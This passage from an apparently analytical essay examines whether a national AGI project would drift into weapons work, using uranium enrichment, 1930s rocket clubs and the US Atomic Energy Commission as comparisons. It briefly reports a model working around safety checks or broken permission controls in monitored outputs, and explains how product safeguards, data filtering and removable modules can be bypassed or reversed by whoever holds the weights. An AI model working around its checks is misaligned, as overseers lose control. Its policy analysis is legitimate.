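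A lead over a rival also has no end point. The commission combined the goal of acquiring AGI, which a program can finish, with the goal of leadership, which it can't. The Manhattan Project could complete a bomb, but a country that is a year ahead today has to keep working to stay a year ahead. The lead might also be hard to measure. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. If he is right, officials could learn little about who was ahead from the usual ways of comparing armed forces, and they might fall back on whatever they could count, such as chips and test scores.

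Rivalry can also lead a government to set a civilian target. President Kennedy's main reason for the Apollo program was competition with the Soviet Union, but the target he set was to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before the end of the 1960s. NASA, a civilian agency, could meet that target without building a weapon. A government could likewise start an AGI project out of rivalry and give it a civilian target, but none of the American crash-program proposals does so.

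### A program that has nowhere to drift

When a state founds an AGI project to gain military superiority, building weapons is part of the project's original purpose, as it was for the Manhattan Project, so it isn't drift. If critics call it drift, supporters can reply that nothing has changed. The time to object to the purpose itself is before Congress votes to fund the project.

A project that was military from the start can still drift if it breaks its promises. Aschenbrenner would offer countries that give up their own superintelligence projects a share of the peaceful benefits and a commitment not to use superintelligence against them offensively. A project that began with those commitments and his defensive priorities would have drifted if it then quietly moved its staff to attack planning.

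His promise about civilian uses would be harder to hold anyone to. He expects private companies to develop them once the first danger has passed and the world is stable, much as Boeing made bombers for the Air Force before it used the technology in the 707 airliner. The precedent is fair, but he gives no date or test of stability and does not say who would decide that the danger was over, so officials could keep postponing the civilian phase without ever abandoning it.

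The administration's current language has a similar gap. Trump has told the Super Intelligence Force to preserve American leadership while protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026). Jay Clayton, who chairs the force, treats leadership and protection as one aim, saying that the country faces more known and unknown risks whenever it is not in the lead. If a future AGI project adopted that wording, its officials could use nearly all its computing time for weapons and describe the work as protecting the public.

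## Whether general-purpose AI can be kept apart from military use

Premise 2 of the critics' argument is that engineers cannot separate general-purpose AGI from military use by technical means. Whether that is true depends partly on whether they try to separate a capability, a trained model, or a deployed product. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a computer program. A trained model is a file of weights that contains many capabilities. A deployed product is a model plus what its developer puts around it, such as software that screens requests and rules about who may open an account. A developer can sell a fairly safe product that runs on a dangerous model, or try to keep one dangerous capability out of a model that has many others.

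Most people would use a national AGI project's models only through its products, but the project's director would also control the weights and the training. The director might therefore be able to get around safeguards that block military use by the public.

### The uranium comparison

Governments have long faced a similar problem with uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors burn fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. Inspectors can therefore measure a sample to learn whether it is reactor fuel or weapons material, without relying on what the plant's managers say they intend.

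The marker is weaker than it looks, because a plant does most of the work early. Engineers measure that work in separative work units (SWU). They first give each batch a value per kilogram that depends only on x, its fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the total value that leaves the plant minus the value that enters it:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their fractions of uranium-235. Because no uranium-235 disappears, F = P(p − w)/(f − w). If a plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, producing one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 SWU. The same formulas give how much of that work a plant has already done if it stops partway.

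| Material | Uranium-235 | Kilograms needed for 1 kg of weapons-grade | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.711% | 218 | 0% |
| Reactor fuel | 4.5% | 21.4 | 69% |
| Threshold for "highly enriched" | 20% | 4.6 | 90% |
| Weapons-grade | 90% | 1 | 100% |

The early stages of enrichment take a lot of work because the centrifuges have so much material to process. By the time the plant has reactor fuel, it has discarded 197 of the 217 kilograms of waste. A country with a stock of reactor fuel is therefore more than two-thirds of the way to weapons-grade uranium. But the fuel is useless for a bomb until the country puts it back through its centrifuges, which inspectors might notice.

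Inspecting an AI model's weights doesn't show whether it can write a cyberattack, because the weights look like any other file of numbers. Evaluators have to test what the model does, and a low score may only mean that they tested it badly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, accept that attacks like theirs on a model's safeguards give only a lower bound on its worst behavior. A model also often needs no conversion for military use. Copies of the same weights can work for a hospital and an air force at once, whereas a kilogram of uranium goes into either a reactor or a bomb.

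### Why the same skills serve both

The overlap between civilian and military uses is easiest to see in programming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found a set of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser, and version 148 fixed the flaws behind them. Anthropic then gave newer models those crashes as starting points and told them to build working attacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its latest models, Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Claude Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a real browser would be harder to attack.

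A programmer who repairs such a flaw has to understand which input makes the program write to the wrong place in its memory. An attacker needs the same understanding, and must also craft the input so that the program runs the attacker's code. That takes more skill, but it is still programming. Mythos 5.1, a general model that Anthropic presents as an advance in coding, professional work and scientific reasoning, is also the strongest at cyberattack that the company has released.

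However, a model can be about as useful as another for finding software flaws and much less useful for exploiting them, which gives developers some room to favor defenders. Anthropic also tested its models on roughly 830 entry points in open-source software, without hints about where the flaws were. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7 percent of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4 percent, but Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets and Opus 5 on only 4.

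Civilian and military planning also overlap. A delivery company assigns vans to parcels and an air force assigns aircraft to targets, both under limits such as time and fuel. In the military version, which operations researchers call the weapon-target assignment problem, the planner is given the chance that each weapon destroys each target and looks for the assignment that minimizes the expected value of the surviving targets. The equations differ from those of a delivery schedule, but a model that can turn a description of one problem into a working program can probably do the same for the other. There is less evidence for this than for hacking, because armed forces publish few test results.

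Some military AI systems build on civilian models. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists two command systems that their makers have demonstrated: Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from China's People's Liberation Army. Both started from Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta released to the public. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military applications of AI "unusually small".

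How much a model's scientific ability helps with weapons work varies by field. Mythos 5.1 leads on most of the life-science tests that Anthropic uses, including protein design and organic chemistry. Anthropic also judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts who could develop a new one. Knowledge is a smaller part of the problem for nuclear weapons, because a bomb also needs uranium-235 or plutonium, which inspectors can look for.

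### Two products from one model

Anthropic sells the model from its Firefox test under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It released both on 1 September 2026, and their weights are identical. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 is for approved people and organizations. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards on biology, and looser safeguards on cyber work are to follow.

Two checks limit ordinary customers' access to Fable 5.1's full cyber ability. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cyber work. A separate AI model then examines each flagged conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on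 cyber tasks.

Anthropic tries to sort cybersecurity work by whether it mainly helps defenders or attackers. Customers may use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all that an attacker has. The sorting is imperfect, and the checks still block some harmless work. Anthropic has not found any bypasses of the most serious kind, though it expects that some exist.

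These checks are a substantial barrier to ordinary customers, but they do much less to keep AI away from armies. Neither is part of the weights, so anyone with a copy can run the model without them. Access tiers also tend to favor the state. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic worked with the US government to deploy Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In September the company was limiting Mythos 5.1 to certain American organizations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). A developer that reserves its strongest tools for its most trusted customers will often end up giving them to its own government. It can still forbid particular uses by contract, but it loses much of its power to enforce the terms once the customer holds the weights.

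### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to stop a capability from forming by removing the relevant text before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with knowledge about biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Their stricter filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and no better than chance in one format. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

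O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biology text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models lasted far longer, and the researchers describe them as resistant to all of this training.

But the attack was small, using one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) take the same result as a rough measure of what reversing the filter requires, and estimate that it would cost under $100 for someone who already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on data and tests, and truly dangerous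 material would be harder to collect.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. These models learn to predict missing parts of a protein as a language model predicts text. The filtering hardly changed performance on other proteins, but the largest filtered models did worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Most of that loss came from one family, the retroviruses. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and even the most expensive recovery cost only $47 to $79 in computing.

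That retraining used at most about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. By contrast, a plant that starts with reactor fuel still has to do 31 percent of the separative work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Tokens and separative work are different units, but the gap between the two percentages is large.

More precise filters remove a capability more effectively. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation to about one-thirtieth.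 The filtered models did slightly worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and no worse in the rest of science.

Rathi and Radford found that restoring a removed skill takes a smaller share of the computing used in the original training as models grow, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. None of these experiments used models close to frontier size.

A program might prefer to keep dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and trained a separate one on text about each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learned, while the rest of the model learned only some of the time. With a module switched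 off, the model performed much like one that had never seen that subject, and this held for models of up to 5 billion parameters. One training run thus replaced five. *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), which describes a related method, proposes giving the public the reduced model and approved users the full one.

All these experiments removed subjects with a recognizable vocabulary, but general abilities are harder to isolate. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers. That is weak evidence about whether a model that programs well could still break into a browser without the module. They warn that where an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method". Coding and cyberattack overlap this way. A developer could filter out hacking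 manuals, but a system that couldn't program would not be an AGI.

Filtering also can't prevent a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant passage with each question, their filtered models answered well. An agency could connect a filtered model to a classified library and recover much of the knowledge that filtering removed.

### What armed forces still have to add

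A general model needs much more work to become a finished military system. Software that recognizes submarines needs sonar recordings, which navies keep secret. A system for planning air raids needs the true range of the aircraft, the stock of munitions and the latest enemy positions, and it has to run on networks cut off from the internet. Warhead designers rely on measurements from nuclear tests. The United States carried out more than a thousand of these tests before it stopped in 1992.

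Testing also takes time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustments fits it more closely to the test sites, so it may fail in the tropics even though its training covered them. Such failures are hard to detect in advance because engineers can't fully trace how the model reaches its decisions. The researchers want tougher validation for AI that helps choose targets, which would widen the gap between a civilian model and a usable weapon.

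Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubt that commercial models belong in defense at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that many AI systems would count as unsafe and insecure for military use under established safety engineering. In that field, a society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays below the limit. Chauncey Starr, who helped found the field, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target a thousand times lower. Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using looser tests instead and citing a race with China to justify them.

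Better scores since 2025 don't answer this objection, because a model with a high average can still have rare, unexplained failures. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it examined. That rate is low for an office assistant, but an engineer certifying a missile system would want to know the cause of such failures and be able to rule it out.

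The objection is weaker for work where failed attempts do little harm. An intelligence agency can try a hundred attack programs on a copy of the target and keep the one that works. A model could therefore be unfit to control a missile battery and still be very useful for hacking. Officials can also accept the risk and deploy an unfit system anyway, which is what Khlaaf and Myers West fear.

### When the director wants the barriers removed

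If the director of a national AGI project, or a minister above the director, decides that the civilian model should do military work, the checks around the product won't stop them, because the staff have the weights. A removable module is hardly more of an obstacle. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module's contribution from zero to full restored the missing capability and left the rest of the model's performance unchanged. If the program had deleted the module, or had filtered its training data from the start, the staff would have to retrain the model.

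A state differs most from a terrorist in its ability to retrain a model. A shortage of suitable text may stop a small group, but a defense ministry has weapons laboratories full of it, and the program may well have kept the documents it filtered out. The computing is also easy to hide. The most compute-intensive recovery in the protein experiment took 12 to 20 hours on a single chip. Retraining a frontier model would take far more, but probably still a small part of the project's computing, so an observer watching the military share of the budget could miss it.

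Separations survive only when they depend on something the director does not control. If another agency holds the sonar recordings or the nuclear test data, the director needs its cooperation. Fissile material stays under its own guards and accounting, and a missile system still needs months or years of trials on a military range. A separate custodian who holds the weights and has to approve any retraining could also slow a director, though the custodian's independence would depend on law and organization rather than engineering.

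Premise 2 is therefore largely right about the trained model but weaker for particular weapons. Cyberattack is the clearest danger, because it needs little beyond the model, a target and some computing power. A dependable technical limit would require building something narrower than AGI. A protein model, for example, couldn't plan an air campaign even if it were retrained on military manuals, but it would also be unable to do most civilian work.

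## Rocketry societies taken over by armies

In the early 1930s the German and Soviet armies wanted rockets, so they hired the best people from volunteer rocket clubs whose members hoped to fly to the Moon and the planets. The history of these clubs is some of the clearest evidence for premise 3 of the critics' argument, that military priorities tend to displace civilian ones.

Both clubs worked on liquid-fuel rockets, which burn alcohol or gasoline with liquid oxygen. These are harder to build than gunpowder rockets, but a large one can carry a heavy load, such as a crew or a warhead, much farther.

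### The club in Berlin

The Verein für Raumschiffahrt (Society for Space Travel, or VfR) started in Breslau in 1927, and its statutes committed it to preparing for voyages to neighboring worlds. Three years later one of its members, the former fighter pilot Rudolf Nebel, obtained a disused munitions depot in the north of Berlin as a test ground. In *Die „Narren von Tegel“*, a history of the site, Siebeneichner (2017) concludes that the club got the land thanks to the Army's support. Army officers visited to ask about progress but apparently did not interfere.

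The club never had many more than 700 paying members, whose dues were its main regular income. Volunteers lived on the site and worked for meals and a bed. Klaus Riedel, one of Nebel's closest colleagues, wrote to his grandmother in November 1930 asking for old mattresses, blankets and two stoves. Nebel charged outsiders to watch demonstrations and published appeals for help in building a spaceship. By the end of 1931 the volunteers had run 270 engine tests and launched 87 rockets, but membership had fallen to 300 in the Depression and no rich investor had come forward.

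Karl Becker, who ran the ballistics and munitions section of the German Army Ordnance Office, began looking into rockets in 1929. According to *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005), Becker told senior officers in December 1930 that rockets could replace heavy artillery and deliver poison gas. One colonel answered that if Germany did not move quickly, another country might surprise it with the new weapon. The Treaty of Versailles, which restricted Germany's armaments, did not mention rockets, but Petersen treats this as a bonus rather than the reason for the work.

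Becker had given 5,000 marks toward one rocket project in 1930, but broke off contact when Nebel talked openly about the money. Becker tried again in 1932. *Endlich verortet*, a German study of the Army's early test stands, dates the secret demonstration that followed to 22 June. Nebel, Riedel and a 20-year-old student, Wernher von Braun, took a rocket to the Army's proving ground at Kummersdorf, south of Berlin, with orders to arrive at four in the morning. Nebel had promised an altitude of 3.5 kilometers, but the rocket rose about 600 meters and crashed.

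The officers conceded that the engine had worked, but decided that they could not trust Nebel and that the Army should build rockets itself. The historian Michael Neufeld, whose research both Petersen and Siebeneichner use, found that plans for a liquid-fuel test stand at Kummersdorf date from two days after the failure. The Army then offered von Braun 300 marks a month and the chance to do his doctoral research there. He started in December 1932, and the officers later told him he could bring anyone he liked. Neufeld dates the Army's own liquid-fuel program from von Braun's arrival.

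Petersen's description of the two sites makes the attraction plain.

| | The club's test ground | Kummersdorf |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Meals and a bed | 2,400 to 8,000 marks a year for civilian staff |
| Liquid oxygen | Volunteers poured it into the rocket by hand | Tanks on the test stand fed it to the engine automatically |
| Measurements | Few, and almost no records of launches | Flow, pressure, temperature and thrust |
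| Police limits | After a rocket hit a police barracks in 1931, at most 5 kg of fuel and launches only on weekdays | None |
| Visitors | Paying public, journalists, foreign enthusiasts | People whom the Army had approved |

### From Kummersdorf to the V-2

Becker disliked the amateurs' publicity, but the Weimar constitution prevented him from stopping them until Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. By the end of 1934 the Army had hired the rocket groups' leading members or forced nearly all the groups to collapse. It also denounced Nebel to the Gestapo for breaking secrecy. *Werner Brügel, Editor of "Men of the Rocket", 1933* (Rohrwild, 2024) describes how Brügel, at 18, published a collection of rocket researchers' self-portraits just before the Propaganda Ministry banned such books, apparently at the Army's urging. The authorities also forbade his planned radio lectures and international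 rocketry database.

The ban only partly explains the end of the VfR. Its leaders expelled Nebel in 1933 for alleged fraud, and the city ended the lease on the test ground after the club failed to pay a large water bill. Siebeneichner suggests that the popular story of a Gestapo raid made the club's end seem more heroic than its internal quarrels did. The VfR might well have failed even if the Army had not intervened, but the Army made sure that nothing replaced it.

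Von Braun soon helped set the program's direction. In a paper for a June 1935 meeting with the Air Ministry, he proposed a single center for rocket engines with a permanent staff of specialists. He also opposed giving the Army's documents to private companies. Neufeld calls the paper the birth certificate of Peenemünde, the research base that opened on the Baltic coast in 1937. In a HistoryNet interview, Neufeld called von Braun "indispensable" there because of his rare skill as a manager. Riedel and several others from the club eventually joined him.

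In October 1942 the Peenemünde engineers launched the first successful V-2, a 46-foot ballistic missile that flew about 125 miles. By Petersen's count, the German armed forces had fired nearly 2,200 of them at London and Antwerp by April 1945. The SS made concentration camp prisoners build the missiles in an underground factory, and perhaps as many as 20,000 people died in the camp complex that served it. The V-2 was also a poor military investment, and an expert interviewed by the National WWII Museum argues that Germany would have done better to build conventional aircraft.

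### GIRD and the Soviet institute

The Soviet Union had its own craze for spaceflight in the 1920s. News of an American inventor's supposed plan to send a rocket to the Moon spread widely among the Soviet public (Siddiqi, 2004, *Deep Impact*). In the early 1930s, enthusiasts in Moscow, including Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, formed GIRD, the Group for the Study of Reactive Motion.

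Accounts of the group's funding differ. A photo caption from Siddiqi's book *Challenge to Apollo*, reproduced on a NASA archive page, says that members paid for their own projects until the Soviet Directorate of Military Inventions began funding them. Weebau's *Russian rocketry before WW II* says the state was involved earlier, through a government-sponsored defense society and then directly from 1932. Either way, the group had military backing when it launched its first rocket on 17 August 1933, which reached 400 meters.

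Five weeks later Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the Red Army's most senior commanders, signed a decree merging GIRD with the Gas Dynamics Laboratory in Leningrad, which developed rockets for the military. The merged organization was called the Reactive Scientific Research Institute (RNII). At the end of October the government placed it under the civilian ministry for heavy industry, according to RussianSpaceWeb, but Tukhachevsky remained its patron. This illustrates Selznick's point that an organization chart may not show who has influence.

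Ivan Kleimenov, who had run the Leningrad laboratory, became head of the institute. Korolev was his deputy only briefly. RussianSpaceWeb attributes this to personality conflicts, but the two men also disagreed about the work. Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak, who replaced Korolev as deputy, gave priority to solid-fuel rockets that the armed forces could use soon, while Korolev wanted to develop liquid-fuel engines and winged missiles. The winged missiles were weapons too, so neither plan would have led to spaceflight soon. Korolev kept working on them after losing his post, and in 1937 he complained that other groups had delivered engines and stabilizers late.

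The engineers' dependence on one patron then became dangerous. The secret police arrested Tukhachevsky in May 1937, and RussianSpaceWeb describes how the purge spread through his political and professional connections. The police arrested Kleimenov and Langemak on 2 November, and the state executed both men within months. They arrested Korolev in June 1938, and he spent part of his sentence in a labor camp before moving to a prison design bureau. The institute's solid-fuel research continued after the arrests and led to the Katyusha rocket launchers that the Red Army used from 1941.

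### Why the engineers went along

The simplest reason rocket engineers went to work for the Army was money. In 1932 Arthur Rudolph lost his job at the Heylandt Works, one of the few companies that had paid for rocket research. He and a colleague asked the Nazi storm troopers, Germany's main scientific foundation and several companies for support, but all of them refused. In 1933 the Army gave them a contract. The colleague squandered the money and disappeared, so Rudolph finished the engine on an extra 300 marks while living on unemployment pay of 7.50 marks a week. The Army then hired him. Dornberger (1963), who ran the Army's rocket program, wrote that the Army built rockets in its own workshops because no competent company was interested and the work had to be secret.

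Secrecy also strengthened the Army's position once it had hired the engineers. They could no longer charge for demonstrations or publish results that might attract another sponsor. Even other parts of the government found it hard to ask questions. When budget officials wanted to know why the program had bought Christmas sparklers in summer, Dornberger's staff replied that they were for experiments, and then for secret experiments. The officials gave up. (The engineers wanted to use the sparklers to light an engine.)

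The history of the American Interplanetary Society helps separate the effect of money from that of the ban. Its president, G. Edward Pendray, visited the Berlin test ground in 1931. No American government banned private rocketry, and the society survived for decades under another name. But when four of its members founded a rocket company in 1941, their first important customer was the US Navy. Enthusiasts can therefore end up in military work without a ban, though a ban removes any chance of a civilian branch of the field.

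The engineers also had choices. Von Braun later compared the Army to a golden cow that he and his friends wanted to milk, and admitted that they had few moral scruples about how their invention might be used. Nebel told an interviewer in 1931 that his club had no warlike aims, but in either 1932 or 1934 he circulated a leaflet on the military potential of "rocket torpedoes". Willy Ley, the club's vice president, emigrated to the United States in 1935. Most of the others found it easier to stay, and many were nationalists who had no objection to rearming Germany.

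The VfR does not meet the strict definition of mission drift, because it existed on paper until 1941 with its original purpose. Its members went to work for the Army, which was building weapons from the beginning. GIRD comes closer to drift because the state merged the whole group into an institute with other priorities, but the state did so by decree, which is an open decision even if the members did not make it.

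The word "drift" fits the engineers better. In 1932 von Braun accepted a stipend and a place to write his thesis. In 1935 he was arguing for a permanent weapons center, in 1937 he joined the Nazi Party when asked, and by 1944 he was helping to run a program that used slave labor. Nobody asked him to agree to all of this at the start. Petersen attributes the staff's complicity to professional ambition, the shared life of a secret base, military pressure and fear, and thinks that only a fraction of them were committed Nazis. Much of the testimony on motives comes from participants who had reputations to protect after the war, so their actions are safer evidence.

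### A laboratory that left the Army

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California moved from weapons work toward space. It grew out of rocket experiments by students and amateurs at the California Institute of Technology in 1936, and from 1939 the US military paid for its work, which grew to include guided missiles. Its engineers kept an interest in space. In 1954, according to the California State Military Museum, they proposed a satellite jointly with von Braun's team, by then working for the US Army in Alabama. The government chose a rival project, Vanguard, whose rocket failed publicly in December 1957. The two Army teams launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, a few weeks later.

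According to NASA's history of the period, the Vanguard failure added to support for a single civilian space agency, which Congress created in 1958. The new agency wanted both JPL and von Braun's team. Time's *Battle for Brains* reported that December that the Army bitterly opposed this. Under a compromise by President Eisenhower, NASA got JPL, with its staff of 2,300, and the Army kept von Braun's group. The group moved to NASA in 1960.

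Eisenhower's order did not make JPL entirely civilian. *Executive Order 10793* (1958, National Archives) exempts whatever related primarily to military operations and weapons development, and directs NASA to provide the Defense Department with research support at the laboratory as far as NASA's own programs allow. But the general direction of the work changed, and JPL became best known for sending probes to the planets.

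JPL's engineers left Army control through a second government patron rather than private money. The new patron had its own budget and a civilian purpose, and a president was willing to overrule the Army. German engineers in 1934 and Soviet engineers in 1937 had no such alternative. JPL's case also shows that a laboratory can still change its purpose after nearly twenty years of military funding, though its staff needed a political shock to get out.

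### Where AI companies differ

The leading AI companies sell to businesses and the public rather than depending on a single buyer. Their customers far outnumber the VfR's 300 dues-paying members, and the companies could lose a military contract and still pay their staff. They also pay top researchers far more than a government agency normally can, whereas in 1932 the Army offered wages to men who were working for meals.

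Civilian revenue helps a company turn down government money, but it offers less protection if the government uses force. Hugo Junkers built airliners as well as warplanes, and in 1933 the Nazi government made him hand over his patents and a majority of his company's shares. Two years later the Army let his former company work on its secret rocket engines, but only four employees could know about the project, and they had to work in shops closed to everyone else. A large AI company could likewise house a small classified team while most of its staff and revenue remained civilian. The United States has independent courts and free elections, which Nazi Germany lacked, so a seizure like Junkers's is much less likely there, but even a lawful government can make it harder for a company to do its other business.

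A single US AGI project of the kind its advocates suggest would recreate some of the German conditions. Suppose that Congress merged the main laboratories, gave the project first claim on advanced chips and stopped anyone else from training models of similar size. A researcher who wanted to work on the most capable systems would then have only one employer to choose from, however much money civilian AI made elsewhere. If that employer also classified its results, researchers who left could not easily show another sponsor what they had done.

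## Weapons and civilian work in one atomic energy agency

The German Army had to hire rocket engineers away from their clubs before they would build its weapons. In the American atomic energy program, weapons designers and civilian scientists worked for the same agency from 1947. The agency could therefore shift toward weapons by reallocating money, uranium and staff, without anyone needing to change employers. Its history is a test of premise 3 for an organization with civilian leaders and a military customer. The Energy Department, which inherited both missions, is in a similar position today and runs the Genesis Mission, the government's program of AI for science.

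### The fight over the 1946 act

When the Second World War ended, the Army still controlled the Manhattan Project's factories and laboratories. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill. The bill would have created a part-time commission with a powerful administrator, allowed serving officers to sit on the commission, and set heavy penalties for revealing secrets. Many of the project's scientists feared that the Army would go on running nuclear research under another name, and went to Washington to lobby against the bill.

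Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December to create a commission of five full-time civilians. Opponents objected that the armed forces would have no say over their most powerful weapon. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could review almost anything the commission did, then accepted a narrower version after public protests. President Truman signed the compromise, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Army at the start of 1947. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority.

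The act gave the military formal access to the commission through the Military Liaison Committee, whose members came from the War and Navy departments. The AEC had to consult the committee on everything the committee considered military, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. If the committee objected to a decision, it could go to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could appeal to the president. Hospitals, universities and electricity companies had no comparable right of appeal. Congress also required a serving officer to direct the AEC's Division of Military Application.

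Congress wanted atomic energy to improve public welfare, raise living standards and promote world peace, but it made all of this subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The scientists had won civilian control, which meant that civilians would make the decisions about weapons, not that the agency's main work would be civilian. Civilian control still had practical effects. When the military asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, Truman refused, and the AEC kept most of them until the 1950s.

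### Where the money went

In April 1947 Lilienthal told Truman that the United States had no assembled atomic bombs. Weapons production became the new agency's most urgent job. The American stockpile grew from 13 warheads in 1947 to 299 in 1950 and 18,638 in 1960. At the end of 1960 the country had three sizable civilian nuclear power plants.

The weapons share of AEC spending depends on how one counts uranium. The agency's accounts listed uranium purchases and enrichment separately from bomb design, although nearly all of that uranium went to the military until the 1960s. If those costs count as weapons spending, military work accounted for most of the AEC's operating spending throughout the 1950s, probably around three-quarters, and closer to half by the early 1970s. These are rough estimates, but the share clearly fell.

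The weapons share fell partly because presidents wanted less weapons material. In January 1964 President Johnson announced a 25 percent cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors. Civilian reactor development and physics research had also grown. But the share fell after the military's needs did, and civilian managers had little control over those needs. In fiscal year 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency received about half of the department's budget, roughly $24 billion of $50 billion.

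### The hydrogen bomb decision

The clearest test of civilian leadership came after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, called for a rapid program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war.

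The eight members who attended the October meeting all opposed a crash program. Six of them thought the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the country to invite others to join it in a pledge not to. Part of the members' objection was moral, since a bomb that size had few targets except cities. They also doubted that the existing design would work. It would need tritium, which the AEC made in the same reactors as plutonium. A reactor uses about one neutron to make an atom of either material, and a plutonium-239 atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom, so making a gram of tritium meant making about 80 fewer grams of plutonium.

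The commissioners voted three to two against the crash program, with Lilienthal in the majority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and McMahon, who now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed for it. Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. He met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950 and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he announced that day that the work would go ahead. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952.

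Civilian leaders lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb, but both sides supported weapons work. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb also recommended producing more fissile material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use. The president made the decision and announced it, so this was not mission drift. The dispute mainly shows how little the commission's civilian character mattered once the president judged that a rival might get ahead. Dissent also became riskier. In 1954 the AEC revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges.

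### The 1954 act and dual-purpose reactors

President Eisenhower wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, he offered to share nuclear materials and knowledge with other countries for civilian use. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under license and gave them access to more of the AEC's technical information, but kept defense as the "paramount objective".

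Much of the civilian technology came from military work. The reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in 1957. Its design grew out of one for an aircraft carrier, and the naval officer Hyman Rickover led the project. Most American power reactors still use ordinary water, either pressurized or boiling, to carry heat, an approach the Navy's submarine program did much to develop. The Navy's money therefore helped the civilian mission, but it also steered the industry toward a type of reactor suited to submarines.

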